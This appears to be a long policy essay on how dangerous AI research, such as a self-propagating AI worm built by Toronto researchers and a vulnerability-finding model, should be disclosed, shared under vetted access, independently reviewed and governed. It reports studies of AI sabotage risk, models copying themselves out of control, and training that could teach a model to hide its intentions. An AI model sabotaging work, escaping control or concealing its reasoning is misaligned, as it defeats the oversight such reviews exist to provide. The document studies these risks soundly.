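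Project Zero withholds its explanation of a vulnerability for 30 days after a patch so that people have time to update. This delay also protects users less than it used to, because a model like Mythos can often work out an exploit from the patch alone. The delay still makes an attack harder for people without such a model, but users need to install the patch almost immediately to be protected from attackers who have one.

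AI may also produce more reports than maintainers can handle. Ransbotham and Mitra's finding about busy periods suggests that full disclosure does the most damage when maintainers are overloaded. Researchers who use AI to find hundreds of flaws may therefore need to agree on a manageable order for reporting them, instead of starting hundreds of 90-day deadlines at once.

### A worm with no single vendor

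Coordinated disclosure fits the weakness that Zhang and colleagues found in the agent program OpenClaw, which let an incoming message rewrite its configuration. OpenClaw's maintainers can receive a private report and then change the program or turn on its protective sandbox by default. The researchers can publish the details after users have had time to update.

The process is slower when several products share a weakness, as Zhang and colleagues believe many agent programs do. Researchers would have to warn several teams at once, and the first to release a patch might reveal the flaw in the others. For example, Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of flaws in computer processors, required work by chip makers, operating system developers and cloud companies, and Project Zero extended its usual deadline to 216 days for them. That is a long time for many companies to keep a secret, but each had a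 definite job to finish.

There is no such group of vendors for the Toronto worm. It chooses its route as it spreads, so if one product were fixed, it would attack another, and the developer of its model can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Network operators can do the most to stop the worm, but there are far too many of them to warn in confidence.

The headline of Page's (2026) Live Science article on such a worm, *You can't patch your way out of it*, slightly overstates the problem. Patching does remove routes, and a worm with fewer routes spreads more slowly, as Code Red did after eleven days of patching. But no patch marks the point at which the worm's design becomes safe to publish. Authors who set a publication date would have to base it on slower and less visible progress, such as how many organisations had divided their networks or replaced default passwords.

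The Toronto team warned several Canadian government bodies before publishing, much as a coordinated disclosure begins with a private report. But none of those bodies could complete the process by issuing a fix. If a worm in a test finds a previously unknown flaw in a product, researchers can still report the flaw to the product's maker, publish it after a patch, and decide separately what to do about the worm.

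## Can details be shared only with those who need them?

Researchers can't warn every network operator about an AI worm in confidence, but they may be able to share withheld details with a few hundred specialists who have passed a check and accepted conditions. This is called vetted access. The US government failed to arrange it for the bird flu papers in 2012, and the Toronto team was still planning it when its worm paper came out. Biologists have had a working scheme since October 2025, and in 2026 AI companies set up larger ones for access to models that are good at hacking.

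### How vetted access works

An applicant tells the custodian, the organisation that holds the material, who they are, where they work and why they want the material. The custodian checks these claims. The applicant then signs an agreement that limits how they may use the material and whom they may show it to. The custodian releases only the tier (level of sensitivity) that the work requires. The custodian also needs a way to record use, end access when a project finishes, and publish material once it is no longer dangerous. This requires funding that lasts long after the original researchers have moved on.

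*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes adapting banks' rules against money laundering to biological AI tools. Banks verify customers' identities, refuse people under sanctions, and then monitor accounts for suspicious patterns. Monitoring matters because an initial check can't detect later changes in a person's intentions or employer.

A custodian can monitor how material is used only if it keeps the material on its own computers. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends offering such tools through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a program they can't copy. The custodian can then log each request and cut off a user who breaks the rules. If the custodian sends a file instead, it can't see what the recipient does with the file or take it back.

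### The rewritten toxins

In late 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft found that free AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that DNA manufacturers' safety checks missed them. The manufacturers compare each order with known dangerous sequences. The redesigned proteins had unfamiliar sequences but, according to computer predictions, shapes similar to the originals, so some might still have been toxic. Screening software at two large manufacturers missed thousands of redesigned versions of the poison ricin.

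The team kept the finding secret for about ten months while it worked with the manufacturers on better software, and extended the tests to 72 proteins. It published the results in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann and colleagues, 2025). On a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann recalled that the first fix took a week or two and the first draft of the paper took a month. Deciding what to publish took a year and a half to two years. Experts gave contradictory advice, and the journal's reviewers asked for sensitive details that the team had left out.

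For each item, the team asked whether publishing it would help an attacker who could already use the free tools. This is the marginal uplift test, and it led the team to print more than it had at first. The 2025 paper contains a lot of information missing from the version the team posted in December 2024. Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, described three tiers of material that stayed out of the paper:

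1. the rewritten protein sequences, which would save an attacker the work of setting up the tools
2. the sequences together with a record of which ones the safety checks caught
3. the code that produces the sequences.

IBBIS holds this material. According to Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*, applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. Alexanian said IBBIS lets people in unless it finds a reason to keep them out. Applicants without an institution can explain why they don't have one, and anyone IBBIS refuses gets a list of reasons and can dispute them.

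Horvitz's team gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. The size of the endowment and the number of requests so far don't appear to be public. This is the most complete design discussed here, but without those figures outsiders can't judge how quickly the committee works, whom it refuses or whether the money will last.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic limited access to a model, Claude Mythos Preview, after finding that it could discover and exploit software flaws better than almost any human. It decided against a general release and started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders early access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million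 in free use.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project in June, including some in power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations where an attack on their software would do the most damage. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

The partners found flaws quickly. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model.

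Repairs have been much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scans this software itself, with Mythos and other models. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws across 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, about 12%. The share of real flaws with a patch is probably somewhat higher, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check, and some may be false alarms. Still, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to send reports more slowly.

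Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was withholding the details. The severity of the flaws is also in doubt. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave only 51.3% of the same flaws those ratings. Early access has clearly led to many repairs, but fewer than the early announcements might suggest. Sharing details of an AI worm could also lead to fewer repairs than expected if the recipients have no staff to act on them.

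On 6 October Anthropic began moving Glasswing's members into the top tier of an expanded scheme, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
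| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None, and the US government helps to review applications |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation applying for either upper tier must confirm that it does background checks and controls the devices its staff use. For Red Team Access, it also needs evidence of its work, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Anthropic generally retains members' data to look for misuse.

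### Malware samples and the Frontier Model Forum

Antivirus companies have exchanged malware samples since the early 1990s, at first mostly among researchers who knew one another. Much of the exchange now goes through services such as Google's VirusTotal. Anyone can upload a suspicious file there, dozens of antivirus programs scan it, and security companies and paying customers can obtain a copy. This works well for malware that is already spreading, because criminals have it anyway and defenders need it within hours. It would be a bad way to share a laboratory worm, because a researcher who uploaded one, even just to see whether antivirus programs recognised it, would lose control of the file.

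The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, shares information rather than samples. In 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. A member could quickly warn the others that a certain kind of harness makes small models more dangerous. But the Forum's members are AI companies, so universities and network operators depend on them to pass such a warning on.

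Governments and security teams often mark documents with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely recipients may share them. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, explains that every label except "clear" requires recipients to control how they store, send and dispose of a document. The labels are quick to apply, but they only work if recipients follow them.

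### Leaks and theft

Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a small group in a private online chat got in partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess the model's location. It reportedly didn't use the model for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that its own systems were affected (Tech Brew, 2026).

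David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking the material in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 5% with 50 people and about 86% with 2,000.

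Anthropic directly limits users in its upper tiers and can close misused accounts. IBBIS relies more on confidentiality agreements, which may deter a careless scientist but not a thief. A leak from IBBIS would do less harm than a leaked worm, because an attacker would still have to obtain the DNA, and many manufacturers now have better checks.

### Slow vetting and exclusion

Biohub, which offers biological AI models, says in its *Request for Research Access* that reviews for restricted work may take up to 30 days. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) says that a recent proposal to restrict biological data might have covered much of the early research on the coronavirus.

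The Toronto worm spread within days, so a defender who applied for help during an outbreak might get it too late. A custodian should approve emergency teams in advance. Granting a lower tier of access while considering a higher one, as Anthropic does, would also help. Faster approval may still not give defenders enough time, since several respondents to GovAI's survey thought even a four-month head start was too short.

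Access can also depend on influence. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, reportedly didn't have the model when the chat group did. In September, for the first time, Anthropic reportedly left the UK's AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing (Kelly, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, 2026).

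If wealthy governments can miss out, a hospital network in a poorer country has little chance of getting access. Glasswing has expanded abroad, though, and Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that it had admitted a few unnamed Indian organisations. CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine development, wants clear, objective criteria for access to its own AI system in place before anyone applies, so that responsible users anywhere can qualify. It discussed the problem with the World Health Organization's African office at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026.

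Anthropic now publishes its criteria for access, which is fairer than making people lobby for it. But certificates and security audits cost money, and independent researchers can't get beyond the lowest tier however skilled they are. IBBIS is willing to hear from people without an institution, which is better for independent researchers, but its committee then has to judge each explanation individually.

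Withholding details from people does more harm when those who have the details can't warn them. Anthropic's original Glasswing agreements required confidentiality. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argued that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks (Quartz, 2026). In May, Anthropic began allowing partners to publish what they found, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. An agreement for sharing details of a worm should likewise let recipients publish defensive advice, while still protecting the code.

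### Export law and custodians that close

Governments can override a custodian's choices. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure it complied, the company disabled both for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. The order lasted until 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described the frustration it caused among security companies.

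No agreement with users can prevent this. A custodian could apply for export licences in advance and arrange for a partner in another country to hold the material too, but an extra copy would give thieves another place to steal it from.

IBBIS has planned for another trusted organisation to take over if it can't continue, and the endowment should keep the scheme independent of yearly grants. Anthropic's scheme depends on the company's continued support, though Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for Glasswing's work.

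### A custodian for AI worms

The Toronto team would need a custodian for everything it withheld, but few applicants would need all of it.

| Material | Who needs it | Form of access |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of the worm's network traffic, without the attack code | Makers of detection tools, emergency teams | Copies, after a quick check |
| Unredacted paper and harness design | AI evaluators | Copies for named people under an agreement |
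| Running worm | Detection engineers, scientists repeating the work | Experiments on the custodian's isolated network |
| Source code | A few inspectors | Reading it on the custodian's premises |

An engineer could send in a new alarm, have the custodian test it against the worm, and receive a report on the results, without the worm's code ever leaving the building. Anthropic already allows something similar when a security company uses Claude for a customer, who receives the finished work but can't give the model instructions. Testing against a worm would cost far more than storing files, because the custodian would need processors, specialist staff and strong containment. The custodian could also log every experiment and stop any that looked like an attempt to improve the worm.

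No existing organisation seems ready to do this alone. IBBIS has suitable rules and has discussed handling other teams' data, but its expertise is in biology. The Frontier Model Forum has the technical knowledge, but its members would judge requests from their competitors and critics. Anthropic can check identities quickly, but other AI companies might not trust it with their research. If the University of Toronto kept the worm itself, the team would control both the secret details and other scientists' ability to check its work, as the Californian laboratory did with the type H toxin.

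The UK's AI Security Institute is a stronger candidate because it already runs simulated networks to test how well models can hack. CERT has handled reports of undisclosed flaws for decades. But both have links to governments that do their own hacking, so foreign applicants could reasonably worry that intelligence agencies would get the worm first. One of them could provide the isolated network while an independent committee with members from several countries decided who could use it, under rules like those of IBBIS. The Toronto team could start with the traffic recordings, which need the least protection, and leave the code where it is until such a committee exists.

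## How can outsiders check claims when the details are withheld?

A custodian can let a few specialists examine an AI worm, but everyone else still has to decide whether to believe the paper. Scientists usually check a result by repeating the experiment with the authors' code and data. If the authors withhold both, readers can't easily tell a strong result from a weak one whose problems were left out. For example, the type H toxin seemed to resist every antitoxin while one laboratory controlled the only samples.

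Even an honest author who removes the harness from a paper on self-propagating AI also removes the best evidence of how much help the model had, a question critics raised about Anthropic's self-replication study. Companies also have a stake in the results. An alarming result can advertise a powerful model or build support for rules that suit the company, while a reassuring one can spare it a delay or expensive safeguards. In both cases, a safety reason for withholding the evidence is convenient for the company, even when the reason is valid.

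### Substitutes for replication

One option is a trusted reviewer who sees everything and publishes a verdict. For the Toronto worm, a reviewer could read the unredacted paper and compare its figures with the original logs. Repeating all 15 week-long runs would be expensive, but checking a sample would catch most serious problems. Suppose the team had misreported five of the 15 runs. A reviewer who checked three at random would have a 74% chance of picking at least one of the five (1 − 10/15 × 9/14 × 8/13). The reviewer has to choose the runs, because authors would offer their best ones. Readers then have to trust the reviewer instead of the authors, which is an improvement only if the reviewer has less to gain from a favorable verdict.

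Authors can also release a safe test environment without the attack, as the Toronto team plans to do with FakeCorp. Other researchers could then check how vulnerable the 33 machines were and run their own agents on them. If another team's agent spread about as far, the Toronto result would be much more believable, but that team would then have its own dangerous worm to keep secret. A failure would be weaker evidence, because the second team might have built a worse harness.

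Many computer science conferences already have volunteers who run the software behind accepted papers and award badges to work that passes. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, lets software earn a badge for working as described without becoming public, provided the reviewers can use it. A conference could review a worm on these terms. The volunteers, often doctoral students, usually download the files to their own computers, but for a worm they would have to log in to an isolated network that someone else runs. A paper could still draw the wrong conclusions from software that earned a badge.

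Finally, authors can commit to releasing the details on a certain date or after a certain event. They can prove later that they haven't changed the material in the meantime by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. In practice, changing even one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. The authors publish

h = H(k, m)

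where m is the file, H is a standard hash function and k is a long random number that they keep secret until the release. Anyone can then repeat the calculation. The random number prevents guessing. If the Toronto team had published a hash of the model's name alone, a reader could have hashed the names of a few dozen small open-weight models and looked for a match. A hash shows that the logs existed in the same form when the paper came out, but it can't show that they are genuine. It also gives readers nothing to check before the release, which could be years away for a worm.

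### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR, an evaluation group that has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, is the best-documented example of a trusted reviewer. The reports cover Anthropic's own models, not worms, but several address whether a model could copy itself out of the company's control.

In August 2025 Anthropic gave METR the full draft of a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model would sabotage people's work in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses both the report's argument and its redactions. METR asked what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound and outweighed the public's interest in knowing, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had cut details of how it trained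 the model, filtered its data and conducted internal research. METR thought the cuts were reasonable and confirmed that the public version marked every one.

METR's conclusion depended partly on redacted evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, so METR asked Anthropic to summarise that evidence. The public report then disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power used for training, but omitted the estimate itself. METR could not verify the estimate.

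The review also corrected a mistake. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions in its reasoning. Such a penalty could teach a model to hide its intentions. Anthropic first replied that the amount of such training had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Readers of the redacted version could not have found this error. METR also arranged to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published.

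METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. This time Anthropic redacted five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR agreed that publishing them would have done Anthropic some harm without helping the public understand the risk much better. It had three minor objections: one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, the public safety label should have mentioned Anthropic's own security, and Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. Most of the redactions protected the company rather than the public, which outsiders may not expect when they see a redaction in a company's safety report.

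METR learned more from private correspondence than from the five passages. It asked more than two dozen questions and dropped or softened some criticisms because of the answers. In one reply, Anthropic disclosed that its test of whether the model could secretly carry out a second task had methodological problems, and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more suspicious of the report's other experiments. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have put information like this in the public report.

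### Weak evidence without a redaction

A report can leave out important weaknesses even when nothing in it is redacted. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The company said none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic had disclosed elsewhere that five of them first gave more worrying answers and changed their minds after the company contacted them.

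Anthropic gave METR the questionnaire and a summary of those conversations. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% and one who thought it was close to zero would have given the same answer. One of the five people Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question, so the summary was inaccurate. METR expected Anthropic to correct it.

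METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but accepted the conclusion because of outside evidence. This included METR's own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of science. Such evidence would rarely exist for a laboratory worm, which would have no record of harmless public use, so a reviewer would depend more on what the authors provided.

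### Better access and more redactions

The terms of these reviews gave Anthropic a lot of control. In both reviews of Opus 4.6, the company could veto publication. It did not, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so readers would probably have noticed if one had failed to appear. But a reviewer who expects to need access next year may hesitate to write a harsh report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under similar terms on Anthropic's August 2026 report and relied only on the internal version. Anthropic made no redactions to their review.

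METR now states at the start of such reviews whether redacted material affected its conclusions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by assuring readers that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the text indicates. This helps readers tell which redactions matter, but it is still far from formal oversight. Sato, a METR staff member who listed the redactions from an evaluation done with OpenAI, thought company review was reasonable for a document "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

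In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators should see it and publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic also wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

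METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

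Better access made METR's judgement more reliable but harder for anyone else to check. In 2025 METR had seen a few redacted passages and could say most of them did not matter. A year later it had seen far more, and readers had to take much of its reasoning on trust. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another qualified reviewer might have read it differently. A second independent team with the same access would be a better safeguard than a longer report from METR.

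The November reviews also showed that a public summary can sound more certain than the private evidence. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. The company's central estimate was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but it also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public sentence was misleading even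 though nothing in it was redacted, so a reviewer of a redacted worm paper should check the summary against the full text as well as the gaps.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires leading AI developers to publish safety documents but lets them redact text to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the stored text could become evidence. But SB 53 does not require an independent reviewer to read that text, so outsiders usually will not know whether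 a redaction was justified.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 gave state officials the right to see a developer's safety plan with only the redactions required by federal law. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought most of the Act, including its approach to published documents, close to California's law.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the European Commission's AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports essentially unredacted, except where national security law restricts this. They publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial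 information. The public may learn less than under California's law, but a regulator reads the full version. This makes the EU's arrangement more useful for claims about self-propagating AI, provided the regulator has staff who can spot a badly designed survey or an easy test network.

These rules all apply to companies that develop large models, so they don't require a university team that builds a worm around someone else's open-weight model to explain its redactions. The team could still follow California's two basic duties with very little effort by labelling each gap with a reason and keeping the full text. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview says the company also asks the internal and external reviewers who see redacted text to comment on whether the cuts were appropriate. A journal could ask its referees to do the same.

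### Two discoveries in cryptography

In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a method for creating digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard meant to resist quantum computers. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that Claude Mythos Preview did the work in about 60 hours. No production system was at risk, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), so the company had little reason to withhold the method.

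Outsiders could check Anthropic's attack on the HAWK signature scheme without trusting the company. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the attack runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers secret keys and forges signatures. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

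Anthropic's other result that day was public but harder to check. It was a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but nobody can run such an attack to completion to confirm that it works. A computer can check a formal proof, but human experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement. Full publication therefore doesn't make every claim easy to verify. A claim that a worm can spread is closer to the HAWK result than to the AES one, because a test can show whether the worm reaches the next machine.

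On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had discovered weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming that researchers at the two companies had separately made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Without the dates, outsiders can't check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses promptly.

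Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already backed the claim. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid." Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

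This confirmation is good evidence that the weaknesses exist. The NCSC employs experts who can judge such a claim, and endorsing a false one would embarrass it. But knowing that the weaknesses are valid tells outsiders little about how serious they are. The AES result from July was valid too, and it endangered no system in use. Even the American statements were hard to reconcile. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the NSA on its own called the discoveries "a significant threat", while the three agencies together saw no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if most attackers can't currently carry out an attack but one by a state would do great damage.

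The confirmation is also less independent than it looks. The NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, so its judgement may rest partly on American analysis. It also has a policy to promote, having long urged organisations to adopt quantum-resistant cryptography, with a 2030 deadline for the most important systems. Whitehouse used the news to insist that the deadlines "aren't optional". That doesn't make him wrong, but a second government's endorsement adds less than would a statement from cryptographers who had examined the attack under a confidentiality agreement and had no such policy to defend.

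Withholding the methods was still reasonable, because people can protect themselves without them. The replacement standards already exist and rest on different mathematics, so a bank can start switching without knowing how the attack works. But it can't tell which systems to replace first, which is a problem for an organisation with thousands of them. The secrecy also may not last long, because if two companies found weaknesses separately within months, a third laboratory could too.

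An official endorsement would be less useful for an AI worm, because defenders have no replacement standard to switch to and need to know how far and how fast the worm spreads. One of the Canadian government bodies that the Toronto team informed could help by saying exactly what its staff had examined. It would be much more useful for staff to say they had watched the worm spread through a network they set up themselves than to call the research credible.

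## Who should decide what is published?

Authors usually decide what to publish about self-propagating AI, because nobody else has both the power and the opportunity to stop them. The Toronto team consulted its university and the Canadian government, but it could have posted the full paper online without asking anyone. One team's judgement may be good enough if only that team has the result, but when several teams have it, letting each decide makes a harmful release more likely, even if all of them are careful and mean well.

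### The most optimistic team decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain this with a simple model. Suppose *N* teams have built similar worms, and each wants to release its code only if the benefits outweigh the harm. Each team's estimate contains a random error. If release would in fact be harmful, and each team independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one team releases its code is

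P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten teams each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The other teams can't undo a release. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse, by analogy with the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

The teams could reduce the risk by comparing their evidence. But they may not know about one another, and describing a dangerous method to nine other groups is itself a kind of release. Alternatively, each team could set a higher cutoff for publishing by asking what it should believe if it were the only team in favour, since the others' decisions not to publish would suggest that it had missed something. In one version of the model, where the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation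 of 1, a lone team should publish whenever its estimate is above zero. With two teams the best cutoff is 0.54, and with four it is 1.

Voting works much better if the teams' errors are independent. The chance that six or more of the ten would then wrongly vote for release is about one in 7,000. However, Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act may be skewed. Researchers who thought an AI worm too dangerous to build would not have one to release, so they would have no vote.

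*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that the curse applies fully only to people who ignore what others' silence implies. In its example, 15 people each have a 75% chance of correctly judging whether a paper would do good. If they all follow their own judgement, a harmful paper has about a 99% chance of being published. If they all allow for the curse, each person who favours publication should go ahead only about 15% of the time. This cuts the chance that a harmful paper is published to about 43%, but leaves an 18% chance that nobody publishes a beneficial one. A joint decision works much better than this private caution, since a majority vote would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

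### When the curse is weaker or works in reverse

Real teams' errors are not independent. Researchers on AI worms read the same papers, test the same models and may share the same mistaken belief about attackers. If all ten teams were always right or wrong together, the chance of a harmful release would be 10%, not 65%, but a vote would be no better than asking one team. Now suppose each team still has a 10% chance of being wrong, but half of that comes from a mistake all ten share and the rest is independent. At least one team would release the code about 45% of the time, and a majority vote would be wrong about 5% of the time. Consulting someone with different knowledge, such as an expert on criminal groups, would be more useful than adding an eleventh similar team.

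Deference can also suppress a warning that the public needs. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of the officials with access presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, and that people may remember beneficial lone acts more readily than harmful ones. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone is usually beneficial. It also observes that people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop somebody else.

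Withholding a warning can also be a mistake, and the same formula applies. If ten people must all approve a warning and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, someone will block it 65% of the time. Five vetoes, one each for the authors, their university, a conference, an expert panel and a government, would block a needed warning 41% of the time. Adding reviewers with a veto therefore doesn't make the system safer overall. It makes more sense to require approval for working code, which few defenders need immediately, and to let authors announce without anyone's permission that the threat exists.

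### Five possible decision-makers

| Decision-maker | Expertise | Speed | Conflicts of interest | Reach | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Know the system best, but may know little about attackers | Immediate | Credit, careers and funding | Their own work | Mostly loss of reputation, after the event |
| University or company | Often weak at universities, strong at AI companies | Days to months | Reputation, and sales for companies | Their own staff | Internal, and seldom public |
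| Conference or journal | Strong on methods, uneven on misuse | Months | Reviewers may be rivals | Authors from most countries, if they submit | Explains decisions to authors, rarely to the public |
| Independent panel | Potentially the broadest | Weeks, if it already exists | Low, if it has independent funding | Those who agree to use it, unless a funder or law requires it | Good, if it publishes its rules and reasons |
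| Government | Strong in security agencies | Fast in an emergency, otherwise slow | Its own hacking, and politics | Strong at home, weak abroad | Courts and legislatures, though secrecy hinders both |

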